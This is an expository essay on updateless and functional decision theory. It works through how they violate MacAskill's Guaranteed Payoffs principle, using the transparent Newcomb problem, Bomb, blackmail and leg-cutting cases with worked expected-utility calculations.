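# Guaranteed payoffs and updateless decision theory: giving up certain money in the transparent Newcomb problem

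## Acts, policies and the Guaranteed Payoffs principle

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should ever take the worse of two outcomes when it knows exactly what both are. It seems almost a truism that it should not, and the philosopher William MacAskill made this a basic constraint on theories of choice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), calling it Guaranteed Payoffs. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which took shape on an internet forum in 2009, violates the constraint. It advises an agent to follow the plan that looked best before the agent learned its circumstances, which sometimes means giving up money the agent could take. UDT's defenders know this and still endorse the advice.

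### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. In the examples below, one dollar is worth one unit of utility. When an agent is unsure what an act will lead to, decision theorists score the act by its expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as a weighted average, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A coin flip that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 50. The agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility.

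Nearly everyone in this debate agrees up to this point, but they disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, illustrates the disagreement. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a clear box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor whose forecasts are right 99% of the time fills the opaque box if she expects one-boxing, leaves it empty otherwise, and then departs.

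Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it. It treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. One-boxing is a sign of a full box, so its expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing is a sign of an empty box, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

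Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities used to calculate an act's expected value can depend on the act, but only causally, and nothing the agent does now can change the contents of a box. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing has an expected value of p × 1,000,000 dollars. Two-boxing has an expected value of p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which equals p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. However, a good predictor foresees this, so people who reason this way usually get only 1,000 dollars.

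### Choosing a policy beforehand

Despite their differences, CDT and EDT both score acts at the moment of choice, using probabilities that already reflect everything the agent has learned. An agent could instead choose a policy before observing anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home". The prior is the probabilities the agent held before the observation in question. Philosophers call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before the relevant facts are known, and *ex post* if it is made after.

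A plan that looks good in advance usually prescribes acts that still look good once the situation arises. Threats are a familiar exception. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where the theory began, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose Bob rarely steals from people who follow through on such threats. Following through is then a good policy, because Alice seldom has to do it. But if Bob steals anyway, revenge takes effort and gains her nothing. Alice should then let the theft go according to CDT, but go after Bob according to UDT.

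The rule itself is short: find the policy with the highest expected utility on the prior, then do what that policy prescribes for your present observation. As a formula, the score of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w)

with the sum running over all possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of a world, and U(π, w) is the utility of the way that world turns out if the agent follows π. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a more general version in which the policy also affects how probable each history of the world is. For the cases in this debate the two come to the same thing.

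UDT is called updateless because an observation doesn't change the sum. When ordinary reasoners learn something, they update by dropping the possibilities it rules out and raising the probabilities of those that remain. An agent following UDT uses an observation only to look up the matching action in a plan whose value doesn't depend on that observation.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent learns nothing relevant before she chooses, so a policy amounts to a single act. The predictor is right in one world (probability 0.99) and wrong in the other (0.01), and the formula gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same values as EDT. UDT and EDT can differ only when the agent sees something relevant before choosing.

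According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai published the idea on 13 August 2009 in a LessWrong post that did not yet use the word "updateless". The post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a computer program that receives an input and must return an output. The program considers every world it might be running in, works out how each would unfold under each possible output, and returns the output with the best total. This first version chose an output for one input at a time. In February 2010, Dai revised it to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once.

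An example from the LessWrong page shows why the revision was needed. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between 10 and 20 dollars. He also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that expects its counterpart to say "10" does best to say "10" too, so it can end up with the smaller sum. An agent that chooses the whole policy says "20" whichever way the coin lands. From here on, "UDT" means the revised theory.

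Functional decision theory (FDT), the target of MacAskill's critique, is a close relative of updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky and Soares, who list Dai among their forerunners, ask the agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and to ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent will reach the same conclusion she does, so when she imagines choosing differently, she should imagine the prediction changing too. Her observations determine which of the function's outputs she is now choosing, namely its output for those observations, but FDT, like UDT, does not use them to rule out possibilities.

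FDT and UDT differ over how an agent should reason about what would have happened if its function had returned something else, a question that proponents of neither claim to have fully worked out. Abram Demski, who works on such theories and replied to MacAskill in the comments on his essay, describes FDT as an umbrella term and UDT as the more concrete illustration. UDT also has the clearer standard of success, which is the highest expected utility on its own prior. The two theories give the same advice in the cases that matter for Guaranteed Payoffs, so an objection based on those cases applies to both.

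### The principle

Guaranteed Payoffs applies only under certainty, which MacAskill defines as the agent having "no uncertainty about what state of nature she is in" and none about the utility that each available act would bring. A state of nature is the set of facts that, together with the act, fixes the outcome. Under certainty, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility." His reason is that expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, so without uncertainty the agent doesn't need it and can just compare the payoffs and take the largest.

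CDT and EDT both satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, because once the state is certain, each act has only one possible outcome, and its expected utility is the utility of that outcome. The principle does not apply to the ordinary Newcomb problem, since the agent cannot see into the opaque box. It therefore does not favor two-boxing there, and a one-boxer who follows EDT can consistently accept it.

UDT can break the principle because a policy may score highly because of its results in worlds the agent now knows are not actual, even though it prescribes the smaller of two known payoffs in the actual world. The agent's sure loss is the difference between those payoffs, which may be modest, as in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, or may be the agent's life, as in MacAskill's own case, Bomb.

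The Guaranteed Payoffs principle differs from the similarly named Guaranteed Principle, which Jack Spencer defends in *An argument against causal decision theory*. Spencer's principle concerns whether a rational agent would rather face a decision in which she knows some option yields a given sum or one in which she knows every option yields less. It leaves open which act she should choose once she faces either decision.

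### Why most observations cause no conflict

A decision theory that ignored evidence altogether would be hopeless, and MacAskill suspected UDT of something close to this. When Demski told him that the relevant standard was expected utility on the prior, MacAskill replied with an example about sandwiches. Suppose someone initially thinks they prefer avocado to hummus, but then tastes both and finds that they prefer hummus. He argued that avocado is the better choice judged by their prior, yet they should obviously take the hummus.

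Demski replies that the objection relies on scoring the wrong thing. Finding that you like hummus and finding that you like avocado are separate states of information, and a policy may assign a different act to each. For example, the prior probability of preferring avocado might be 0.7, with the sandwich you prefer worth 10 and the other worth 4.

| Policy | You prefer avocado (0.7) | You prefer hummus (0.3) | Expected utility on the prior |
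|---|---|---|---|
| Always take avocado | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Always take hummus | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Take the one you prefer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the one you like less | 4 | 4 | 4 |

MacAskill had in mind a comparison between "always take avocado" and "always take hummus", and the first is better. But the best of the four policies is to take whichever you turn out to prefer, and under that policy someone who has found that she prefers hummus takes hummus. I think Demski is right about this example. It shows that UDT must rank policies, as its proponents had stated, and cannot rank bare acts by the prior.

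UDT and ordinary updating agree here because the agent's policy has no influence on which observation she makes, and the outcome in each world depends only on the act she performs in that world. The sum for a policy therefore splits into separate parts, one for each observation she might make, and she can maximise each part without looking at the others. In the hummus part, avocado contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and hummus contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3. An agent who updates drops the avocado part and divides what is left by 0.3, which gives her 4 and 10. Dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so she makes the same choice.

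Dai illustrated the point in his original post with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent always states the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. A statistician who updated after every draw would state the same probabilities, although the agent never explicitly updates.

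The two approaches give different recommendations when one of the suppositions fails, and in the disputed cases it fails because someone has acted on a forecast of what the agent would do. Dai's other example, counterfactual mugging, is such a case. Vladimir Nesov had introduced the puzzle on LessWrong in March 2009. An agent has 100 dollars, and a highly accurate predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent to hand over the 100 dollars. On tails, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega is infallible, an agent with the policy of paying ends up with nothing on heads and 10,100 dollars on tails, an average of 5,050, while an agent with the policy of refusing has 100 dollars either way.

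Now the coin has come up heads, and the agent knows it. It will certainly end up with nothing if it pays and 100 dollars if it refuses. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore requires it to refuse, but UDT requires it to pay. The sum no longer splits into parts, because the act assigned to heads also determines what happens on tails. An agent's policy can also affect which observation it makes, as it does in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent.

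## How the transparent Newcomb problem works

The transparent Newcomb problem changes the ordinary version only by letting the agent see into both boxes before choosing. The agent sees either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing in the big box, which is opaque in the ordinary version. One-boxing still means leaving the 1,000 dollars in the small box, and the predictor is still right 99% of the time.

An agent who can see the contents may choose differently depending on whether the big box is full or empty. The agent's choice can therefore depend on what the predictor does, so the rule "fill the box if the agent will one-box" may not settle whether the predictor should fill it. Writers have dealt with this in different ways, and the predictor's exact rule determines which agents suffer a sure loss and how often.

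### Origins of the case

The case goes back to early work on causal decision theory. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976, published in a book in 1978), Gibbard and Harper defended two-boxing against the complaint that one-boxers end up with more money. They answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays generously for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well, but that this is no argument for being irrational. David Lewis quotes their answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, whose title is the one-boxers' taunt.

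Gibbard and Harper also discussed a variant in which the agent knows what both boxes contain. This variant is awkward for followers of EDT, who one-box in the ordinary problem and cite their winnings in support of their theory. When they can see inside the boxes, they take both, so they end up poor too if the predictor is good. *Riches and Rationality* gives one reply in a dialogue that draws on Gibbard and Harper. Erica, who speaks for EDT, knew that her box was empty, while Fred knew that his contained the million. She argues that they faced different choices because they had different evidence, so Fred's greater wealth doesn't show that she was irrational.

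Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) gave the case the form that most later writers use. His predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw 1,000,000 dollars in the big box, for instance by simulating the agent with that input, and fills the box if the agent would one-box. The forecast concerns a hypothetical situation, so it can be wrong even when the agent's actual behaviour looks as expected. For example, the predictor makes a mistake if she leaves the box empty for an agent who would have one-boxed on seeing the million, even though the agent sensibly takes both boxes when the big one is empty.

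Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher and adopt his rule, as does *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. In the entry's description of the predictor's track record, everyone who has seen a full box so far has one-boxed. Some people who found the box empty have protested that they would have left the 1,000 dollars behind if it had been full, but nobody can test this directly because they never faced a full box.

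Other statements of the problem are less precise. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a demon predictor fills the big box if she "has predicted that a participant one-boxes", but Schwarz does not specify what the participant sees when one-boxing. This omission matters a great deal for an agent choosing a policy in advance, but it does not affect Schwarz's argument, since he holds that taking both boxes is better by 1,000 dollars whatever the big box contains.

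### Why the predictor needs an exact rule

A policy specifies whether to one-box or two-box when the big box is full and when it is empty, so there are four policies. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem*, calls the people who follow them one-boxers, two-boxers, conformists and rebels. A conformist one-boxes if the big box is full and two-boxes if it is empty, and a rebel does the opposite.

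Suppose the predictor tries to forecast the agent's actual choice and fills the box if she expects the agent to one-box. The agent sees whether the box is full before choosing, so filling it amounts to announcing "you will one-box", and leaving it empty amounts to announcing "you will two-box". Whether each announcement would come true depends on the agent's policy for responding to a full or empty box.

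| Policy | Act if the big box is full | Act if the big box is empty | Announcements that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Take the big box only | Take the big box only | "You will one-box" |
| Two-boxer | Take both | Take both | "You will two-box" |
| Conformist | Take the big box only | Take both | Either |
| Rebel | Take both | Take the big box only | Neither |

The rule works for agents who do the same thing whatever they see, but it fails for the other two policies. A conformist makes either prediction come true, so even a predictor who is always right cannot use the rule to decide whether to put a million dollars in the box. A rebel learns the prediction from the box and acts against it, so more computing power or knowledge of psychology would not help the predictor. Someone who cared nothing for money and only wanted to embarrass the predictor could easily follow this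 policy. As Arbital points out, no predictor could apply the unqualified rule successfully to every possible agent.

The remedy is to specify what the agent sees in the situation the predictor forecasts. Dawn Drescher imagines a predictor who simulates the agent. If the predictor shows the simulated agent a full box and goes by its answer, conformists get the million and rebels don't. Showing it an empty box reverses this result. The predictor could also run both simulations, but conformists and rebels would each answer differently in the two, so the predictor would need a default for them.

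A predictor who runs a single simulation, or otherwise forecasts a single reaction, can follow one of two rules:

- **Full-box rule:** she fills the big box if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.
- **Empty-box rule:** she fills the big box if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it empty.

Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Arbital use the full-box rule. The empty-box rule deserves equal attention because MacAskill's Bomb problem has the same form.

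### What the four policies are worth

We assume that the predictor has a 0.99 probability of correctly predicting how the agent would respond to the observation the predictor is considering, whatever that response would be. The formula for expected utility on the prior then gives the value of each policy.

Under the full-box rule, a conformist would one-box on seeing a full box. There is a 0.99 chance that the predictor foresees this and fills the box, in which case the conformist gets 1,000,000 dollars. There is a 0.01 chance that she wrongly leaves it empty, in which case the conformist takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars. The policy therefore has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars. A two-boxer gets the million only when the predictor errs, so its expected payoff is almost a million dollars lower. The same reasoning gives all eight values.

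| Policy | Value under the full-box rule | Value under the empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 |
| Two-boxer | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Conformist | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = **990,010** | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990 |
| Rebel | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,010 | 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = **990,990** |

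Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the full-box figures slightly differently. They let q be the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, and compare only the two responses to a full one. One-boxing on a full box is worth 990,000 + 10q, and two-boxing on it is worth 10,010 + 990q. (Their paper misprints 10,010 as "110,00".) Setting q to 1 or 0 gives the four values in the table. One-boxing on a full box is worth more for every q, so the agent can choose its response to a full box without first deciding what it would do about an empty one.

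Conformists do best under the full-box rule because only their response to a full box affects their chance of getting a million dollars. When the box is empty, they can take the 1,000 dollars in the small box without lowering that chance, which leaves them 10 dollars better off than one-boxers on average. Under the empty-box rule, the response to a full box has no effect on the prediction, so rebels take both boxes when the large one is full and average 990 dollars more than one-boxers.

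Both winning policies can require giving up a guaranteed 1,000 dollars, but in very different circumstances. Under the full-box rule, a conformist finds the million 99% of the time, and each time gives up another 1,000 dollars in plain view. Under the empty-box rule, a rebel nearly always leaves with the money from both boxes. But in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, the rebel sees an empty big box, takes only that box, and gets nothing instead of 1,000 dollars.

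Calculated in advance, these losses average 990 dollars for the conformist and only 10 for the rebel. Yet the rebel's act looks stranger at the moment of choice. A conformist who gives up 1,000 dollars has at least received a million from a predictor who foresaw that sacrifice. A rebel facing an empty box has received nothing for its policy and, in the actual world, never will, because the policy pays only in the far more likely case where the predictor was right.

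Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the full-box rule gives the problem the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her 1,000 dollars once he is safe. A traveller who reaches the city is like an agent who sees the million. If the driver leaves him in the desert, he has no decision to make, so the story has no equivalent of the choice an agent faces on seeing an empty box.

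### What CDT, EDT and UDT recommend

CDT and EDT agree about the transparent problem, and the predictor's rule makes no difference to their advice.

| Theory | The big box is full | The big box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, under either rule | Take both | Take both |
| EDT, under either rule | Take both | Take both |
| UDT, under the full-box rule | Take the big box only | Take both |
| UDT, under the empty-box rule | Take both | Take the big box only |

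CDT's reasoning is the same as in the ordinary problem. If the big box is full, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and taking only the big box gives $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives $1,000 and taking only the big box gives nothing.

EDT gives a different answer than in the ordinary problem because the agent already knows the contents of the boxes, so its choice no longer gives evidence about them. An EDT agent who sees the million and imagines taking both boxes could conclude either that the predictor made a mistake or that the money is an illusion. According to Arbital, it concludes that the predictor made a mistake. The expected value of two-boxing is then $1,001,000, the same as for CDT.

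Agents who follow either theory are therefore two-boxers, as defined in the table of policies. The predictor correctly predicts this 99% of the time, and in those cases the agents find the big box empty and take home 1,000 dollars.

UDT recommends the conformist's policy under the full-box rule and the rebel's under the empty-box rule, so it does not favour one-boxing for its own sake. Its advice to an agent who sees a full or an empty box depends on which of the agent's two responses the predictor tried to forecast.

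Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an FDT agent would reason while looking at the million. The agent asks what would happen if its procedure for dealing with full boxes returned "take both". The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, in which case the agent would see an empty box and follow its procedure for empty boxes. So the agent compares one-boxing, which probably brings $1,000,000, with a hypothetical in which the million it can see was probably never there. This calculation evaluates one response at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to have the agent compare whole policies, but that the difference doesn't affect the cases in their paper.

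### How accurate the predictor must be

The advantage of giving up the 1,000 dollars does not depend on 99% accuracy. Let a be the probability that the predictor is right, again assuming that it is the same for every policy. Under the full-box rule the contest is between conformists and two-boxers, because taking both boxes when the big one is empty costs nothing. Their policies are equally good when

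1,000,000a + 1,000(1 − a) = 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a

which gives a = 1,000/1,999, or about 50.025%. Under the empty-box rule the contest is between rebels and two-boxers, and they break even when

1,001,000a = 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a

which gives a = 1,001/2,001, again about 50.025%. The threshold in the ordinary Newcomb problem is slightly higher, at 50.05%, since a one-boxer there always forgoes the small box. Conformists and rebels each forgo it on only one of the two sights.

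Given these prizes, a predictor barely better than a coin toss would therefore be good enough. The assumption that she is equally accurate about everyone matters more than the exact percentage. Suppose a predictor fills the box for 99% of the people she meets without learning anything about them. If all of them happen to be conformists, she will be right 99% of the time. But a newcomer would do better as a two-boxer, whose policy would be worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000 dollars, than as a conformist, whose policy would be worth 990,010.

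The conformist's policy can be worth more than the two-boxer's even if the predictor is not especially reliable, as long as her forecasts vary enough with the agent's policy. Let f be the probability that a conformist finds the box full, and g the probability that a two-boxer does. Under the full-box rule, the conformist's policy is worth 999,000f + 1,000 and the two-boxer's is worth 1,000,000g + 1,000, so the conformist's is better whenever 999f > 1,000g. For example, if conformists find the million 99% of the time, they do better on average as long as two-boxers find it less than about 98.9% of the time.

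High accuracy about every possible agent, on the other hand, is a strong assumption, because an agent can base its choice on an outside event that the predictor must then forecast too. Arbital gives the example of someone who has until evening to choose, and resolves to one-box only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, finishes the day higher. If the predictor is this accurate, seeing a full box in the morning gives this person strong evidence that the market will rise. They could borrow money to buy options, and might well make more than the million in the box.

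### Why a perfect predictor causes trouble

Some versions make the predictor infallible, which seems simpler. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, for instance, combines the full-box rule with a perfect predictor. This creates no contradiction, even with rebels. The predictor foresees that a rebel would take both boxes on seeing the million, so she leaves the big box empty. The rebel then takes only the empty box, but the prediction is still correct because it was about what the rebel would do if the box were full.

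If the predictor never errs, some of the situations under discussion can never arise. Under the full-box rule, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. An agent that sees a full box and is certain that the predictor never errs can therefore infer, while still deciding, that it won't take both. EDT uses probabilities conditional on two-boxing, but these are ordinarily undefined if the agent already gives two-boxing a probability of zero. Arbital makes the predictor fallible partly to avoid this "distracting problem".

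CDT can still compare the two acts, because it holds the contents of the boxes fixed while varying the choice, and it still recommends taking both boxes. But an agent known to follow that recommendation would not be looking at a million dollars, so the question of what a CDT agent should do on seeing the full box is about a case that the description of the predictor rules out.

Perfect prediction also makes the sure loss universal among conformists under the full-box rule. They all see the million, take it, and leave 1,000 dollars behind. Under the empty-box rule, perfect prediction eliminates the loss, because rebels always find the big box full and leave with 1,001,000 dollars. Their policy is still to take only the big box if it is empty and go home with nothing, but they never have to do this, because the big box is empty only for people who would then take both boxes.

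An objection to UDT based on the empty-box rule therefore needs a predictor who sometimes makes mistakes, which is why Bomb includes a tiny chance of error. Any chance above zero is enough. If the predictor errs once in a million cases, one rebel in a million will see an empty big box beside a small one holding 1,000 dollars. That rebel knows exactly what each choice would bring, and UDT's advice is still to leave the money.

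## The case for taking the sure gain

Critics of UDT think that the rebel who sees an empty big box and leaves 1,000 dollars beside it has made a plain mistake. It doesn't matter to them how rarely this happens, or how well the policy pays otherwise. They have an argument about what probabilities are for, and some examples in which the agent has no ordinary reason to accept the loss. (They also complain that nothing settles which algorithm a brain is running, but that is a separate problem for FDT.)

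### The argument from certainty

MacAskill's reason for Guaranteed Payoffs is that under certainty there is nothing left to weigh using expected utility theory. UDT still gives weight to outcomes that the agent has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent sees that the coin has landed heads but hands over 100 dollars because of what would have happened on tails. Since the agent knows it isn't in the tails world, the weight on tails can only represent how likely tails used to be. Critics say that an agent that wants money wants it in the actual world, where paying leaves it with less.

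EDT satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, as CDT does, so the critics can appeal to the principle without favoring CDT over EDT. This answers a commenter on MacAskill's essay who objected that the principle just assumes that CDT is correct.

### Bomb

MacAskill's example makes the sure loss extreme. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, but you are the last person in the universe, and you will never meet another agent or face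 another situation where someone has predicted your choice.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the 100 dollars. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, and he finds this recommendation much harder to believe than even the worst of CDT's and EDT's odd ones.

The case for Left comes from comparing policies. If the predictor forecast how you would react to seeing the bomb, the problem has the same form as the transparent Newcomb problem under the empty-box rule, with the bomb in place of the empty big box. If there is no bomb, you can take Left for free, so the policies worth comparing differ only in what you do when there is a bomb. Let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death.

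| Policy | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left even if it holds a bomb | No bomb, so you lose nothing | Bomb, so you lose D | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right if Left holds a bomb | Bomb, so you pay 100 | No bomb, so you lose nothing | 100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴) |

Taking Left is the better policy as long as D, the dollar loss that would be as bad for you as burning to death, is less than about $10²⁶. If D is ten billion dollars, the policy has an expected cost of a trillionth of a cent, while the alternative costs almost exactly 100 dollars. People run far greater risks of a horrible death when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

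For someone who puts D above 10²⁶, or thinks no sum could compare with such a death, UDT also recommends Right, so Bomb isn't a case where UDT accepts a sure loss. But this doesn't help UDT much, because a critic can replace the death with a milder injury.

The critics accept this arithmetic but think it irrelevant to someone who is looking at the bomb. Before the prediction, a person with the policy of taking Left had a 10⁻²⁴ probability of finding a bomb there, but once the bomb is in view, taking Left is certain to kill them. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, says that the rarity of the case "doesn't matter", because you know what will happen if you take Left and that you will gain nothing by it.

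Critics accept that a risk can be worth taking even if it turns out badly, so they don't blame a theory for every bad outcome of following it. Defenders compare the complaint about Bomb to a gambler's complaint after losing a good bet. But the gambler learned the result only after betting, while the person in Bomb learns it before choosing and can still take Right.

### A dollar for the blackmailer

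Schwarz makes the same objection with a smaller price and a more familiar situation. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of one dollar. He is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who predicts this well rarely blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

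Schwarz argues that a decision theory should rank the options an agent can still bring about. Once you are being blackmailed, you can lose a dollar by paying or be ruined by refusing. Blackmailers may avoid people who tend to refuse, but refusing now can't give you the benefit of having been left alone. In a 2020 reply to a reader, Schwarz said that the circumstances leading up to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice is right.

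In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz agrees that people who could bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he says that they would then be carrying out a plan, and that nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

Another reader objected that FDT would pay the dollar if the blackmailer were fallible enough. This is true, and Schwarz agreed that it depends on how fallible he is. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, a policy of paying costs $1, while a policy of refusing costs an average of $100,000 times the probability that he threatens a refuser by mistake. Refusing is better only if that probability is below one in 100,000. At one in a thousand, refusing costs $100 on average and UDT recommends paying. The example therefore requires a remarkably accurate blackmailer. Schwarz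 answered that he only needs such a case to be possible.

### The leg

One reply to both Bomb and the blackmail case is that people who follow UDT's policy will hardly ever have to make the sacrifice. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) makes this reply to Bomb, pointing out that someone whose decision theory recommends Left virtually never faces a bomb.

The Bentham's Bulldog essay describes a case where the sacrifice is routine. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates you to find out whether you would painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking up. She wakes you only if she predicts that you would. Waking up is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years and must decide whether to cut off your leg.

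Let W be the value of waking up and L the cost of losing the leg. People who would cut off the leg wake up 99.9% of the time, so their policy is worth 0.999 × (W − L). People who would keep it wake up only when the predictor makes a mistake, so their policy is worth 0.001 × W. UDT therefore recommends cutting off the leg unless L is more than about 99.9% of W.

The essay calls this recommendation crazy. You are already awake, so cutting off your leg can't make waking up any more likely. And 999 out of every 1,000 people who follow the policy wake up and have to cut off a leg.

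The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the traveller reaches the city because the driver expects him to pay. Many people think the traveller should pay, but he owes his life to someone who wants the 1,000 dollars, and it would be shabby to cheat her. In the present case, nobody wants the leg. A critic can say that decency towards the driver explains why paying seems right, and that the policy loses its appeal when there is no driver.

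### What the examples take away

| Case | What the agent knows | What UDT recommends | What else the agent could do | How often a follower of the policy faces this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | There is a bomb in Left | Burn to death | Pay 100 dollars | Once in 10²⁴ cases |
| Blackmail | The blackmailer has made his threat | Accept ruin | Pay one dollar | Less than once in 100,000 cases, if ruin is as bad as losing 100,000 dollars |
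| Leg | It has been awake for thirty years | Cut off its leg | Keep it | 99.9% of the time |

In ordinary life, people have many good reasons to stick to a policy even when it hurts. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay protection money may discourage the next gang, and a firm that honours an expensive contract will find it easier to sign another. CDT can account for these reasons because the act helps to cause future benefits.

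The critics' cases remove the ordinary reasons for following a policy when doing so hurts the agent. In Bomb, the predictor is dead and there is nobody left to impress. The blackmail victim knows that nothing similar will happen again. Cutting off the leg brings no benefit. The agent also knows exactly what each act will lead to, so it can't justify the sacrifice as a gamble. If it still has a reason to follow the policy, that reason must be that the policy was a good one to have.

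The payoffs must also include everything the agent cares about. Plenty of people would rather be ruined than give a blackmailer a cent. Schwarz points out that CDT also tells someone this proud to refuse. They get what they most want of the available options, so they don't suffer a sure loss. Readers who find refusal admirable may be imagining a victim like this, but Schwarz's victim cares only about the dollar and the ruin.

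### Replacing the bomb with a fine

A commenter on MacAskill's essay thought Bomb was a rigged example. He imagined a button that gives you $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. He said most people wouldn't press it, even though the risk is negligible, because people are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, and perhaps making the predictor less accurate.

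If e is the predictor's error rate, the policy of always taking Left costs 1,000e dollars on average, and the policy of taking Right when there is a fine in Left costs 100(1 − e). Taking Left is better if e is below 1/11, or about 9%. At an error rate of 5%, it costs 50 dollars on average, compared with 95 for the alternative. But one time in twenty, someone following UDT will see a fine of 1,000 dollars in Left and take it, when they could pay 100 dollars by taking Right.

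The commenter may be right that Bomb makes people underrate the policy. If the thought of burning to death puts you off a policy with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of it, you are probably making the same mistake as with the button. However, the critics object to the act, and someone looking at the bomb doesn't have to estimate a tiny probability. With a fine in the box, UDT's recommendation is no longer horrifying, but the objection still applies because following it means paying 1,000 dollars to avoid paying 100.

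### What the predictor predicted

Bomb also doesn't specify what the simulation sees, a question raised by another commenter on MacAskill's essay. Suppose it sees an empty Left box. It will take Left, since that costs nothing, and the predictor will leave the box empty. If you then find a bomb, the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes. Your reaction to the bomb didn't influence her prediction, so UDT recommends paying the 100 dollars, just as the critics do. UDT recommends Left only if the simulation sees a bomb.

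Some defenders reply that in that case you can't be sure you aren't the simulation. This is the main argument of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), which denies that anyone following FDT takes Left knowing for certain that they will burn.

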